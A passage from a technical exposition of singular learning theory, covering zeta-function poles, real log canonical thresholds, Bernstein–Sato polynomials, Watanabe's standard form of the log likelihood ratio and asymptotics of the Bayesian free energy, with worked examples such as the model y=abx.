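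The prior can also raise the ratios. If it vanishes on part of $W_0$, we have to resolve it together with $K$, and the powers it contributes add to the $h_j$. Jeffreys' prior can raise $\lambda$ to $d/2$ or more in this way.

### Why every resolution gives the same answer

The definitions of $\zeta$ and the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ do not involve $g$, so the largest pole of $\zeta$ and the order of that pole are the same for every resolution.

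Equivalently, $\lambda$ can be described without complex numbers. The integral of $u^{-2ks+h}$ from 0 to 1 is finite exactly when $s<(h+1)/(2k)$, so $K^{-s}$ is integrable against the prior exactly when $s<\lambda$. Saito's *On real log canonical thresholds* (2007) defines the threshold by integrability and derives the minimum formula from that definition. *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics* (2026) also starts from integrability, and identifies the threshold with the rightmost pole.

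### From the pole to the free energy

Lin remarks that the link between the zeta function and the large-sample integral seems strange at first. It becomes clear once we group parameters by their value of $K$. Let $v(t)=V'(t)$ be the derivative of the prior volume, so that $v(t)\,dt$ is the prior mass of parameters with divergence between $t$ and $t+dt$. This is the density of states, a name borrowed from physics, where $t$ would be an energy. Then

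$$\zeta(z)=\int_0^\infty t^z\,v(t)\,dt,\qquad Z(n)=\int_W e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw=\int_0^\infty e^{-nt}\,v(t)\,dt .$$

The zeta function $\zeta$ is the Mellin transform of $v$, and the partition function $Z(n)$ is the Laplace transform of $v$. We can therefore go from the pole to $v$ and from $v$ to $Z(n)$.

**From $\zeta$ to $v$.** The inverse Mellin transform recovers the density from an integral along a vertical line to the right of all the poles:

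$$v(t)=\frac{1}{2\pi i}\int_{c-i\infty}^{c+i\infty}\zeta(z)\,t^{-z-1}\,dz .$$

For small $t$, the factor $t^{-z-1}$ shrinks as $z$ moves left, so we shift the line to the left. When it crosses $-\lambda$, the integral picks up a residue. If $\zeta(z)\approx C/(z+\lambda)^m$ near the pole, the residue has leading term

$$\frac{C}{(m-1)!}\,t^{\lambda-1}\left(\log\tfrac1t\right)^{m-1}.$$

The logarithms appear because the residue at a pole of order $m$ involves derivatives of $t^{-z-1}$ in $z$ up to order $m-1$, and each differentiation multiplies by $-\log t$. The integral that remains after shifting the contour is of smaller order in $t$.

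**From $v$ to $Z$.** Put $t=s/n$ in the Laplace transform. The power of $t$ gives $n^{-\lambda}$, and $\log(1/t)$ becomes $\log n-\log s$, which $\log n$ dominates. The remaining integral over $s$ is the gamma function:

$$Z(n)\approx\frac{C\,\Gamma(\lambda)}{(m-1)!}\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}.$$

Minus the logarithm of this is the penalty already derived from the volume.

Shifting the line requires $\zeta$ to decay fast enough along vertical lines. When it does not, we can apply the same argument directly to $Z(n)$, which is the integral of $\Gamma(-z)\,n^z\,\zeta(z)/(2\pi i)$ along a vertical line between $-\lambda$ and 0. This integral converges because the gamma function decays exponentially in the vertical direction.

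Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, states the free energy theorem for random data in terms of this pole. The theorem allows a prior restricted to a region defined by analytic inequalities, and it requires the log likelihood ratio to be analytic in $w$ with a finite fourth moment.

### Two checks

For $K=a^2b^2$ on the unit square, no resolution is necessary, and the two integrals separate:

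$$\zeta(z)=\int_0^1a^{2z}\,da\int_0^1b^{2z}\,db=\frac{1}{(2z+1)^2}=\frac{1/4}{(z+\frac12)^2}.$$

Hence $\lambda=\frac12$, $m=2$ and $C=\frac14$. The table follows the pole through each transform.

| Quantity | Leading behaviour in general | For $a^2b^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\zeta(z)$ near $-\lambda$ | $C\,(z+\lambda)^{-m}$ | $\frac14(z+\frac12)^{-2}$ |
| Density $v(t)$ | $\frac{C}{(m-1)!}\,t^{\lambda-1}(\log\frac1t)^{m-1}$ | $\frac14t^{-1/2}\log\frac1t$ |
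| Volume $V(\varepsilon)$ | $\frac{C}{\lambda\,(m-1)!}\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(\log\frac1\varepsilon)^{m-1}$ | $\frac12\varepsilon^{1/2}\log\frac1\varepsilon$ |
| Partition function $Z(n)$ | $\frac{C\,\Gamma(\lambda)}{(m-1)!}\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$ | $\frac{\sqrt\pi}{4}\,n^{-1/2}\log n$ |

The entry for $v$ is exact on $0<t<1$, since $\zeta$ has no other pole. Differentiating the earlier result $V=\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1+\frac12\log\frac1\varepsilon)$ gives the same density.

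The entry for $Z$ is only the leading term. Lin gives a formula for all the coefficients in the expansion, using derivatives of the gamma function. Here it yields

$$Z(n)\approx\frac{\sqrt\pi}{4}\,n^{-1/2}\,(\log n+1.96),$$

with an exponentially small error. At $n=1000$, the leading term alone is about 22% too low. On the scale of the free energy this is a shift of about 0.25, which shrinks only like $1/\log n$.

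Squaring $y^2-x^3$ to get $K=(y^2-x^3)^2$ halves every ratio in the cusp's resolution table. The ratios become $\frac12$, $\frac12$ and $\frac5{12}$ for the three exceptional divisors, and $\frac12$ for the curve itself. Only $E_3$ attains the minimum, $\frac5{12}$, so $\lambda=\frac5{12}$ and $m=1$. The penalty is $\frac5{12}\log n$, less than half of the $\log n$ for a regular model with two parameters.

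The weighted substitution $x=p^2$, $y=p^3q$ confirms this pole without the table. Over the region $0<x<1$, $|y|\le2x^{3/2}$, with a uniform density,

$$\iint K^z\,dx\,dy=\int_0^12p^{12z+4}\,dp\int_{-2}^{2}|q^2-1|^{2z}\,dq=\frac{2}{12z+5}\int_{-2}^{2}|q^2-1|^{2z}\,dq .$$

The integral over $q$ converges for $\mathrm{Re}\,z>-\frac12$. At $z=-\frac5{12}$ it is finite and positive, so a simple pole remains. The parameters outside this region cannot cancel this pole, because $K^z$ is positive there too when $z$ is real.

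### Gelfand's question and Bernstein's operators

These zeta functions are older than learning theory. In 1954 Israel Gelfand asked whether the integral of $|f|^z$ against a smooth function always extends to the whole plane in this way. The question belongs to the theory of distributions, where extending the integral to $z=-1$ helps define $1/f$ where $f$ vanishes. Joseph Bernstein and Sergei Gelfand published a proof in 1969, and Michael Atiyah gave one in 1970 using Hironaka's theorem and the chart argument above. In 1972 Bernstein found a proof for polynomials that doesn't need resolution of singularities. The lecture notes *Bernstein–Sato Polynomials and Zeta Functions of Singularities* cover this history and include worked examples.

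Bernstein's idea was to use differentiation to lower the exponent. For $f=x^2$, differentiating $f^{s+1}=x^{2s+2}$ twice gives

$$\frac14\,\frac{d^2}{dx^2}\,f^{s+1}=(s+1)\left(s+\tfrac12\right)f^{s}.$$

Multiply by a smooth prior $\varphi$ that vanishes near the ends of its interval, set $s=z$, and integrate by parts twice:

$$(z+1)\left(z+\tfrac12\right)\zeta(z)=\frac14\int x^{2z+2}\,\varphi''(x)\,dx,$$

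where $x^{2z}$ means $(x^2)^z$. The original integral converges for $\mathrm{Re}\,z>-\frac12$, but the one on the right converges for $\mathrm{Re}\,z>-\frac32$. Dividing by the polynomial therefore extends $\zeta$ by one unit to the left, and repeating the step covers the plane.

For every nonzero polynomial $f$, Bernstein proved that there are a differential operator $P$, with coefficients polynomial in $x$ and $s$, and a nonzero polynomial $b(s)$ such that

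$$P\,f^{s+1}=b(s)\,f^s .$$

The $b$ of lowest degree with leading coefficient 1 is the Bernstein–Sato polynomial, or b-function, of $f$. It also exists locally for analytic functions. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) applies the equation directly to $K$. Masaki Kashiwara proved that all roots of $b$ are negative rational numbers, a result included in *D-modules in birational geometry* (2018).

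### What the roots say about λ

A root need not be a pole of $\zeta$. In the example $f=x^2$, the roots are $-\frac12$ and $-1$. At $z=-\frac12$, the right-hand side is $\frac14\int|x|\varphi''\,dx=\frac12\varphi(0)$, so $\zeta$ has a pole if the prior is positive at zero. At $z=-1$, the right-hand side is $\frac14\int\varphi''\,dx=0$, so there is no pole.

Saito showed that $-\lambda$ itself is always a root of $b(z)$. Multiplying $\zeta(z)$ by $b(z)$ and integrating by parts, as above, leaves only integrals of $K^{z+1}$, which stay finite at $z=-\lambda$. Since $\zeta$ has a pole there, $b(-\lambda)$ must be zero. The same argument shows that the order $m$ of the pole is at most the multiplicity of the root.

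It is tempting to go further and take $-\lambda$ to be the largest root and $m$ its multiplicity, as the lecture notes do. Sums of squares refute both rules. For $K=x_1^2+\dots+x_d^2$, the Laplace operator plays the part of $P$, up to a factor of 4, and

$$b(s)=(s+1)\left(s+\tfrac d2\right).$$

This $K$ is the divergence of a regular model, which has $\lambda=d/2$. With three or more parameters, the largest root is $-1$, so the rule would give $\lambda=1$ instead of $d/2$. With two parameters, $-1$ is a double root, but the pole is simple and $m=1$.

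The largest-root rule gives the correct threshold over the complex numbers. *Jumping Coefficients of Multiplier Ideals* credits this result to Yano, Lichtin and Kollár. The polynomial $b$ is the same whether we treat $f$ as a real or a complex function, but $\lambda$ depends only on real parameters.

The b-function gives a finite list of candidates for $\lambda$. For the cusp $f=y^2-x^3$, it is $b(s)=(s+1)(s+\frac56)(s+\frac76)$. Applying its operator twice lowers $f^{2s+2}$ to $f^{2s}$, so the roots of the b-function of $K=f^2$ are among those of $b(2s)\,b(2s+1)$. This leaves six possible values for $\lambda$: $\frac5{12}$, $\frac12$, $\frac7{12}$, $\frac{11}{12}$, $1$ and $\frac{13}{12}$. Sufficiently tight upper and lower bounds on $\lambda$ would then identify the correct one, but computing $b$ for a realistic model is itself hard.

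Some of the remaining roots have an analytic meaning. As $s$ grows past $\lambda$, $K^{-s}$ stops being integrable, but $|q|K^{-s}$ can still be integrable if the analytic function $q$ vanishes in the right places. The values of $s$ at which the set of such functions $q$ shrinks are the real jumping numbers, and $\lambda$ is the smallest. Saito proved that if $c$ is a jumping number below $\lambda+1$, then $-c$ is a root of $b$, a result also listed in the survey *Singularity invariants related to Milnor fibers* (2010). The converse fails, at least over the complex numbers. *Jumping Coefficients of Multiplier Ideals* gives the example $x^5+y^4+x^3y^2$, for which $b$ has roots between $-1$ and $0$ that do not come from jumping numbers.

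### What the volume reveals about the resolution

We have gone from a resolution to the volume $V(\varepsilon)$. In *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets*, Grulha (2026) studies the opposite direction for holomorphic functions of complex variables. He concludes that the expansion of the volume determines the actual poles of the zeta function, with their orders and leading coefficients, but not the list of ratios that a resolution produces.

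We recover the terms from $V$ one at a time. The limit of $\log V/\log\varepsilon$ gives the leading exponent (twice the threshold in Grulha's complex convention). If we divide $V$ by $\varepsilon$ raised to this exponent and by a power of $\log\frac1\varepsilon$, the quotient converges to a nonzero constant for exactly one power. That power gives the order of the pole, and the constant gives its coefficient. We then subtract this term and repeat with the remainder.

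A ratio that does not give a pole contributes nothing to the volume. For $x^2+y^2$ with a uniform prior on the unit disk, polar coordinates give $\zeta(z)=1/(z+1)$. Blowing up the origin once resolves the function and gives an exceptional divisor with ratio 1. If we then blow up a point on that divisor, the new divisor has ratio $\frac32$, but $\zeta$ has no pole at $-\frac32$. Grulha gives the complex version of this example.

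Deciding which candidates are poles can be difficult even in two variables. For $x^4+x^2y^3+y^7$, Grulha finds the ratios $\frac5{12}$ and $\frac37$, which give the first two terms of the volume. The next Taylor term at the second divisor adds the candidate $\frac47$. Two neighbouring charts make contributions of opposite sign at $\frac47$, and Grulha leaves open whether these cancel completely.

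His expansion has one term per pole, but a pole of order greater than 1 needs more than one. For example, the double pole for $a^2b^2$ contributes both $\frac12\sqrt\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon$ to the volume. The subtraction still works if one removes each power of the logarithm in turn.

Recovering $\lambda$ numerically this way would be slow. For $a^2b^2$, the quotient $\log V/\log\varepsilon$ should tend to $\frac12$, but it is 0.31 at $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ and only 0.40 at $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$. Anyone estimating $\lambda$ from volumes therefore has to fit the logarithmic factor as well as the power.

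## Adding random data: the standard form of the log likelihood ratio

The largest pole of $\zeta$ describes how $\int e^{-nK}\varphi\,dw$ shrinks, but the posterior distribution depends on the sample through $K_n$. For one observation $x$, the log likelihood ratio is

$$f(x,w)=\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p(x\mid w)},$$

so that $K(w)=\mathbb{E}[f(X,w)]$ and $K_n(w)=\frac1n\sum_i f(X_i,w)$. The two differ by an error with standard deviation $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}f/n}$. In well-behaved models the variance of $f$ is proportional to $K$ near $W_0$, which makes the error about $\sqrt{K/n}$. Where $K$ is much larger than $1/n$, the error is small compared with $K$. Where $K$ is about $1/n$, both are about $1/n$. Most of the integral comes from exactly these parameters, so the noise does not become negligible as $n$ grows.

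Half of the comparison is easy. Let $Z(n)$ again be the partition function without noise, and let $\mu_n$ be the probability distribution proportional to $e^{-nK}\varphi$. Jensen's inequality gives

$$-\log\int_W e^{-nK_n}\varphi\,dw\;\le\;-\log Z(n)+n\int (K_n-K)\,d\mu_n .$$

The last term has mean zero, so the average free energy is at most $nL(w_0)-\log Z(n)$, however large the variance of $f$. Proving a lower bound requires controlling how far $K_n$ can fall below $K$, and this again uses the geometry.

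### A ratio with no limit

The natural way to compare the noise with $K$ is to write

$$K_n(w)=K(w)-\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{K(w)}\;\xi_n(w),\qquad \xi_n(w)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{K(w)-f(X_i,w)}{\sqrt{K(w)}} .$$

At any fixed $w$ with $K(w)>0$, $\xi_n(w)$ is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. On $W_0$ the expression for $\xi_n(w)$ becomes $0/0$, and its limit as $w$ approaches a point of $W_0$ can depend on the direction of approach.

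This already happens in a regular model. Take $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+S$, with standard normal noise $S$, uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and a true function of zero. Along the ray at angle $\theta$, $f/\sqrt K$ tends to $-\sqrt2\,(x_1\cos\theta+x_2\sin\theta)\,S$, so every direction gives a different random variable. A blow-up removes the ambiguity. Put $w_1=u$ and $w_2=uv$:

$$K=\tfrac12u^2(1+v^2),\qquad f=u\left(\tfrac12u\,(x_1+vx_2)^2-(x_1+vx_2)S\right).$$

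Now $f/u$ is analytic even at $u=0$, because the direction $v$ has become a coordinate.

A regular model does not need this, since one can expand $K_n$ to second order instead, but that alternative is not available for a singular model. *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (Watanabe, 2009) uses the example $a\sin(bx)+c\sin(dx)$ with a true function of zero. Along the ray $(a,b,c,d)=(t,t,0,0)$ the function is approximately $t^2x$, and along $(t,2t,-2t,t)$ it is approximately $-t^4x^3$. The limit of $f/\sqrt K$ at the origin is thus a multiple of $xS$ on the first ray and of $x^3S$ on the second, and no quadratic expansion at the origin can reproduce both.

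### Factoring the log likelihood ratio

Watanabe's solution combines resolution with a condition on $f$. The log likelihood ratio has relatively finite variance if there is a constant $c_0$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X,w)^2]\le c_0\,K(w)\qquad\text{for all }w\in W.$$

Since $K$ is the mean of $f$, this bounds the mean square by a multiple of the mean.

The condition holds whenever the model contains $q$, apart from problems in the tails. In that case $p_0=q$, and since $p(x\mid w)$ integrates to 1, $\mathbb{E}[e^{-f}]=1$. Therefore

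$$K(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[f+e^{-f}-1\right].$$

The function $t+e^{-t}-1$ is at least a positive constant times $t^2$ on any bounded interval, which gives the inequality for bounded $f$. For large positive $t$ it grows only linearly, so unbounded $f$ needs an extra hypothesis. *Singularities in learning theory and desingularization* (Takamura and Aoyagi, 2014) restates the hypothesis from Watanabe's 2009 book. Let $M(x)$ be the largest value of $|f(x,w)|$ over a complex neighbourhood of $W$. The hypothesis is that, for some $\epsilon>0$, the product of $M(x)^2$ and the supremum of $p(x\mid w)$ over $K(w)<\epsilon$ has a finite integral over $x$.

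Regular models also satisfy the condition, even when they do not contain $q$, because near the single optimum $w_0$ the mean square of $f$ is at most a constant multiple of $|w-w_0|^2$, and $K$ is at least a positive constant multiple of $|w-w_0|^2$.

Now take a chart in which $K(g(u))=u^{2k}$, and expand $f(x,g(u))$ in powers of $u_1$. Suppose the first nonzero term were of degree $i<k_1$. For typical values of the other coordinates, $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ would then shrink like $u_1^{2i}$ and $K$ like $u_1^{2k_1}$, which is faster, and the inequality would fail close to $u_1=0$. So $u_1^{k_1}$ divides $f$. The same argument works for every coordinate, and

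$$f(x,g(u))=a(x,u)\,u^k$$

with $a$ analytic in $u$. Taking expectations gives $\mathbb{E}[a(X,u)]=u^k$.

Watanabe (2010) points out in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* that both relatively finite variance and resolution of singularities are necessary. The two-input regression above has relatively finite variance in its original coordinates, but $f/\sqrt K$ has no limit there. Resolving $K$ constrains only the average of $f$, so without the variance condition $f$ itself could be much larger.

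Substituting the factorisation into $K_n$ gives the standard form:

$$K_n(g(u))=u^{2k}-\frac{u^k\,\xi_n(u)}{\sqrt n},\qquad \xi_n(u)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left\{u^k-a(X_i,u)\right\}.$$

Nothing in $\xi_n$ involves a division any more, so it makes sense above $W_0$ too. It has mean zero, and its covariance between $u$ and $v$ is $\mathbb{E}[a(X,u)a(X,v)]-u^kv^k$. When the model contains $q$, its variance at every point above $W_0$ is 2, because $K\approx\frac12\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ there. (Some papers print the summand as $a-u^k$, which does not match the minus sign in the standard form. The slip does not affect the limiting distribution, which is symmetric.)

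As $n$ grows, $\xi_n$ converges in distribution to a Gaussian process $\xi$ with the same covariance. The convergence is uniform in $u$, that is, in the space of continuous functions with the maximum norm. Pointwise convergence would not be enough, because the partition function integrates over all $u$ and a narrow spike in $\xi_n$ could dominate the integral. Analyticity rules out such spikes because the coefficients of the power series of $a(x,u)$ are bounded by a function of $x$ times a geometric sequence. On a slightly smaller region, finitely many coefficients therefore determine $\xi_n$ up to a small uniform error, and the ordinary central limit theorem applies to them.

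### Proof of the free energy formula

Write $\|\xi_n\|$ for the maximum of $|\xi_n|$ over the resolved parameter space, using the original definition of $\xi_n$ where $K>0$. This maximum stays bounded in probability. Since $|xy|\le\frac12x^2+\frac12y^2$,

$$\left|\sqrt n\,u^k\xi_n(u)\right|\le\tfrac12\,n\,u^{2k}+\tfrac12\|\xi_n\|^2 .$$

So the noise can change the exponent $-nK$ by at most half its size plus a bounded amount. Integrating gives

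$$e^{-\|\xi_n\|^2/2}\,Z\!\left(\tfrac{3n}{2}\right)\;\le\;\int_W e^{-nK_n}\varphi\,dw\;\le\;e^{\|\xi_n\|^2/2}\,Z\!\left(\tfrac n2\right).$$

Both $Z(3n/2)$ and $Z(n/2)$ are of order $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$, because multiplying $n$ by a constant changes only the factor in front. Taking minus the logarithm and adding $nL_n(w_0)$ proves the free energy formula, with a remainder bounded in probability.

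To find the bounded term, we need the integral itself. Parameters with $K\ge\epsilon$ contribute an exponentially small amount. The rest splits into boxes $[0,1]^d$ through the smooth weights already used for $\zeta$, with $\xi_n$ changing sign on pieces where $u^k$ is negative. On each box the integral is

$$\int_{[0,1]^d}\exp\left(-n\,u^{2k}+\sqrt n\,u^k\xi_n(u)\right)u^h\,\psi(u)\,du .$$

Group the points by $t=nu^{2k}$, which turns the exponent into $-t+\sqrt t\,\xi_n(u)$. The measure $u^h\psi(u)\,du$ gives the points near a fixed $t$ a weight of approximately

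$$\frac{(\log n)^{m-1}}{n^\lambda}\;t^{\lambda-1}\,dt\,du^*.$$

Order the coordinates so that the first $m$ have ratio $\lambda$. The measure $du^*$ sits on the set where those coordinates vanish, and on the others it equals

$$du^*=\frac{\psi(0,u_{m+1},\dots,u_d)}{2^m\,(m-1)!\,k_1\cdots k_m}\prod_{j>m}u_j^{\,h_j-2\lambda k_j}\,du_j .$$

The exponents $h_j-2\lambda k_j$ are above $-1$, because the remaining ratios exceed $\lambda$, so the total mass is finite. A chart contributes at this order only if it attains both the smallest ratio and the largest multiplicity. Watanabe's name for the coordinates of such a chart is "essential". Summing over these charts shows that the $O_p(1)$ remainder in the free energy formula is $\chi(\xi_n)$ plus an error that tends to zero in probability, where

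$$\chi(\xi_n)=-\log\sum\int du^*\int_0^\infty t^{\lambda-1}e^{-t+\sqrt t\,\xi_n(u)}\,dt .$$

The functional $\chi$ is continuous, so $\chi(\xi_n)$ converges in distribution to $\chi(\xi)$. The "constant" in the free energy is therefore a random variable, and its spread does not vanish as $n$ grows. In a regular model that contains $q$, the noise lowers the average of this variable by $d/2$. This reduction appears as the factor $e^{d/2}$ in the constant that *Singular learning theory* (Pepin Lehalleur, 2024) gives for the regular case.

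### The product of two parameters, with noise

For $y=abx+\text{noise}$ with a true function of zero, every object above has an explicit form. Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the two parameters, to keep the letter $a$ free for the quotient. Let the noise have variance 1 and scale the input so that $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=2$. Then $K=u_1^2u_2^2$, no resolution is necessary, and

$$f=\tfrac12u_1^2u_2^2x^2-u_1u_2\,xy,\qquad a(x,y,u)=\tfrac12u_1u_2\,x^2-xy .$$

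The mean of $a$ is $u_1u_2$, as it should be. The process is

$$\xi_n(u)=A_n+u_1u_2B_n,\qquad A_n=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_i x_iy_i,\qquad B_n=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_i\left(1-\tfrac12x_i^2\right).$$

On the two axes, which make up $W_0$, $\xi_n$ equals the single random number $A_n$, whose variance is 2. The $B_n$ term disappears from the limit because $u_1u_2$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$ in the region that contributes most of the integral.

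With a uniform prior on the unit square, the only essential point is the corner. There $du^*$ is a point mass of $\frac14$, and

$$\chi=-\log\left(\frac14\int_0^\infty t^{-1/2}e^{-t+\sqrt t\,A_n}\,dt\right)=\log\frac{4}{\sqrt\pi}-\frac{z^2}{2}-\log\big(2\Phi(z)\big),$$

where $z=A_n/\sqrt2$ is approximately standard normal and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For $z=0$ this is 0.81, the value without noise. A sample with $z=1$ gives $-0.21$ and one with $z=-1$ gives 1.46. The asymmetry arises because the unit square contains only non-negative products $ab$, so a sample that suggests a negative slope fits worse. On the square from $-1$ to 1 the $\Phi$ term cancels and leaves $0.81-z^2/2$.

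### Prediction and maximum likelihood

The process $\xi$ affects both the bounded term and the expected training loss. Watanabe derives from the standard form that this loss is $L(w_0)+(\lambda-2\nu)/n$ to leading order, which is $2\nu/n$ below the expected loss of Bayesian prediction. The singular fluctuation $\nu$ is half the expected posterior variance of $\sqrt t\,a(X,u)$ in the limit, so it depends on the covariance of $\xi$ as well as on $K$. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) corrects for the gap of $2\nu/n$ by estimating it from the sample with the posterior variance of the log likelihood.

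Maximum likelihood instead minimises $t-\sqrt t\,\xi$ over $t$, which gives $t=\xi^2/4$. The fitted parameter $\hat w$ therefore lies where the fluctuation is largest, and $K(\hat w)$ is approximately the maximum of $\xi_n^2/(4n)$ over the points above $W_0$. If $W_0$ is large and $\xi$ varies a lot along it, this maximum can be much larger than a typical value. Watanabe gives this as a reason to prefer Bayesian inference in singular models.

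### What a user has to check

The proof relies on the following conditions, as well as on independent draws from one distribution.

1. The parameter space is compact, and finitely many analytic inequalities define it. Compactness keeps the number of charts finite. Without it, $W_0$ may be empty. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$ for $w\ge0$, and the true coin always lands heads. Then $K=\log(1+e^{-w})$ only approaches zero. Under the prior density $ce^{-cw}$ the volume is $V(\varepsilon)\approx\varepsilon^c$, so the prior alone sets the coefficient of $\log n$. A boundary that is not analytic can destroy the power law altogether. For $K=x^2$ on the region $0\le y\le e^{-1/x}$, $0<x\le1$, together with the origin, $V(\varepsilon)$ vanishes faster than any power of $\varepsilon$.

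2. The log likelihood ratio is analytic in $w$ as a function-valued map. Near each parameter it must equal a power series whose coefficients are functions of $x$ with finite $s$-th moments, converging in the corresponding norm. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the free energy formula for $s\ge2$. Watanabe's 2009 theorem on prediction errors takes $s\ge8$. Analyticity of $K$ alone is not enough, since averaging over $x$ can smooth out kinks in $f$. Pepin Lehalleur names ReLU networks and mixture models as the practical exceptions.

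3. The moments of $f$ are finite. In $y=abx$, an input without a second moment makes $K$ infinite off the axes. An input with a finite second moment but an infinite fourth moment gives a finite $K$ and an infinite $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, so the theorem does not apply. The formula survives in this example anyway, because only $B_n$ misbehaves. The condition is sufficient, not necessary.

4. The log likelihood ratio has relatively finite variance. This can fail only if the model is singular and does not contain the truth, provided the tails cause no trouble.

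5. The prior is a non-negative analytic function times a smooth positive one. If the analytic factor vanishes on $W_0$, one resolves it together with $K$. A prior that behaves like $e^{-1/w^2}$ near the only optimum vanishes to infinite order, and the volume then has no power law. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* also requires positive prior mass on $0<K\le\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon>0$. If there is none near $W_0$, the free energy exceeds $nL_n(w_0)$ by an amount proportional to $n$.

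The assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed can sometimes be relaxed. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) treats reinforcement learning, where the data are not identically distributed, and obtains the same factor $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$ under an analogue of the variance condition.

### When the truth lies outside the model

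Real models rarely contain the true distribution, so the fourth condition deserves the most attention. Regression with noise of variance 1 shows what can go wrong. Let $r_0$ be the true function, $r_*$ the best function in the model, and $D=r_w-r_*$ the difference between the function at $w$ and the best one. Then

$$K(w)=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[D^2]+\mathbb{E}[D\,(r_*-r_0)],$$

while $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ lies between $\mathbb{E}[D^2]$ and a constant multiple of it, if all the functions are bounded. The variance condition fails when the second term of $K$ is negative and cancels almost all of the first.

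This cancellation cannot occur if the functions the model can represent form a convex set. The closest point $r_*$ of a convex set satisfies $\mathbb{E}[D(r_*-r_0)]\ge0$, so $K\ge\frac12\mathbb{E}[D^2]$. The model $y=abx$ on either square therefore satisfies the condition whenever the input and the true function are bounded, even though the model is singular. Neural networks with a fixed number of nonlinear units generally represent non-convex sets of functions, so this argument does not apply to them.

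Watanabe's 2010 paper constructs a failure with one parameter. The truth is a standard normal distribution in the plane, and the model is a normal distribution with the same covariance and mean $(a,\sqrt{a^4-a^2+1})$. Near $a=0$ the curve of means follows the unit circle around the true mean so closely that $K=a^4/2$. The distribution itself changes at first order in $a$, so $\mathbb{E}[f^2]\approx a^2$, which is far larger than $K$. To leading order,

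$$nK_n(a)\approx\tfrac12na^4-\sqrt n\,a\,\xi_1,$$

with $\xi_1$ standard normal. The two terms balance at $a$ of order $n^{-1/6}$, where both are of order $n^{1/3}$. The minimum is about $-0.6\,n^{1/3}|\xi_1|^{4/3}$, and the free energy falls below $nL_n(w_0)$ by this amount. The pole of $\zeta$ is at $-\frac14$ and would have predicted a rise of $\frac14\log n$. The expected prediction loss differs from $L(w_0)$ by a term of order $n^{-2/3}$ instead of $1/n$.

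### More than one best distribution

If the means in this example had lain exactly on the circle, every parameter would have been optimal, and each would have given a different distribution. The variance condition always fails when optimal parameters give different distributions. Suppose $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both optimal, and define $f$ relative to $p(x\mid w_1)$. The mean of $f$ at $w_2$ is $L(w_2)-L(w_1)=0$, so the condition would force the mean square of $f$ at $w_2$ to be zero too, and the two distributions would be the same.

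Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, worked out the case of finitely many best distributions. They assume that the variance condition holds around each one separately, with its own coefficient $\lambda_i$ and multiplicity $m_i$, and derive

$$\mathbb{E}[F_n]=nL(w_0)-\sqrt n\,\mu+\hat\lambda\log n-(\hat m-1)\log\log n+O(1).$$

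The new term has a simple origin. All the best distributions have the same expected loss, but their losses on the sample differ by amounts of order $n^{-1/2}$. Multiplied by $n$, these become differences of order $\sqrt n$ in the log likelihood, and the marginal likelihood follows whichever distribution happens to fit best. The constant $\mu$ is the expected maximum of the corresponding Gaussian variables. For two distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$ it equals

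$$\mu=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left[\log p_1(X)-\log p_2(X)\right]}{2\pi}} .$$

The coefficient $\hat\lambda$ is the average of the $\lambda_i$, weighted by the probability that each distribution fits the sample best, and $\hat m$ is the same average of the $m_i$. If the best distribution were unique, the coefficient would be the smallest local coefficient. Here there are several best distributions, and their fits to the sample differ by order $\sqrt n$, which outweighs any difference of order $\log n$ in complexity.

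If the expected prediction loss has an asymptotic expansion, it must be $L(w_0)-\mu/(2\sqrt n)$ to this order. Bayesian prediction then does better than any single distribution in the model, by a margin that shrinks with more data. The gain comes from samples that two equally good distributions fit almost equally well, which have probability of order $n^{-1/2}$. On these samples the posterior mixes the two distributions, and the mixture has a lower expected loss than either. Nagayasu and Watanabe instead attribute the gain to the posterior's choice of the optimum nearest to the data. But a new observation is independent of the sample, so choosing between two equally good distributions does not by itself lower the expected loss.

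The example is a single sigmoid unit, $1/(1+e^{-(ax+b)})$, fitted to a function that rises from 0 to 1, stays flat and falls back symmetrically. One unit can match only one of the two slopes, so there are two optima, approximately $(a,b)=(5.13,7.71)$ and $(-5.13,7.71)$. Both are regular, with $\lambda=1$. The average free energy was estimated at sample sizes from 100 to 600, using 10,000 to 60,000 simulated samples at each size. The difference between this estimate and the formula stayed about the same across these sizes, which is consistent with a bounded remainder.

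Nagayasu and Watanabe expect such corrections to be of order $\sqrt n$ at most, and a short argument supports this. Analyticity and finite moments are enough to keep $\sqrt n\,|K_n-K|$ bounded in probability, uniformly over $W$. Since $K\ge0$, neither $nK_n$ nor $F_n-nL_n(w_0)$ can then fall below zero by more than order $\sqrt n$. The Jensen bound limits the average free energy from above. Therefore, if only the variance condition fails, the average free energy can be lower than the value predicted from the pole of $\zeta$ by at most order $\sqrt n$, and higher by at most a constant.

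## Simplifying the divergence before resolving it

Hironaka's theorem applies to $K$ directly, but $K$ is an average over the data, and for most models this average has no closed form. For the one-unit network $y=a\tanh(bx)+\text{noise}$ with a true function of zero and noise of variance 1,

$$K(a,b)=\frac12\int a^2\tanh^2(bx)\,q(x)\,dx,$$

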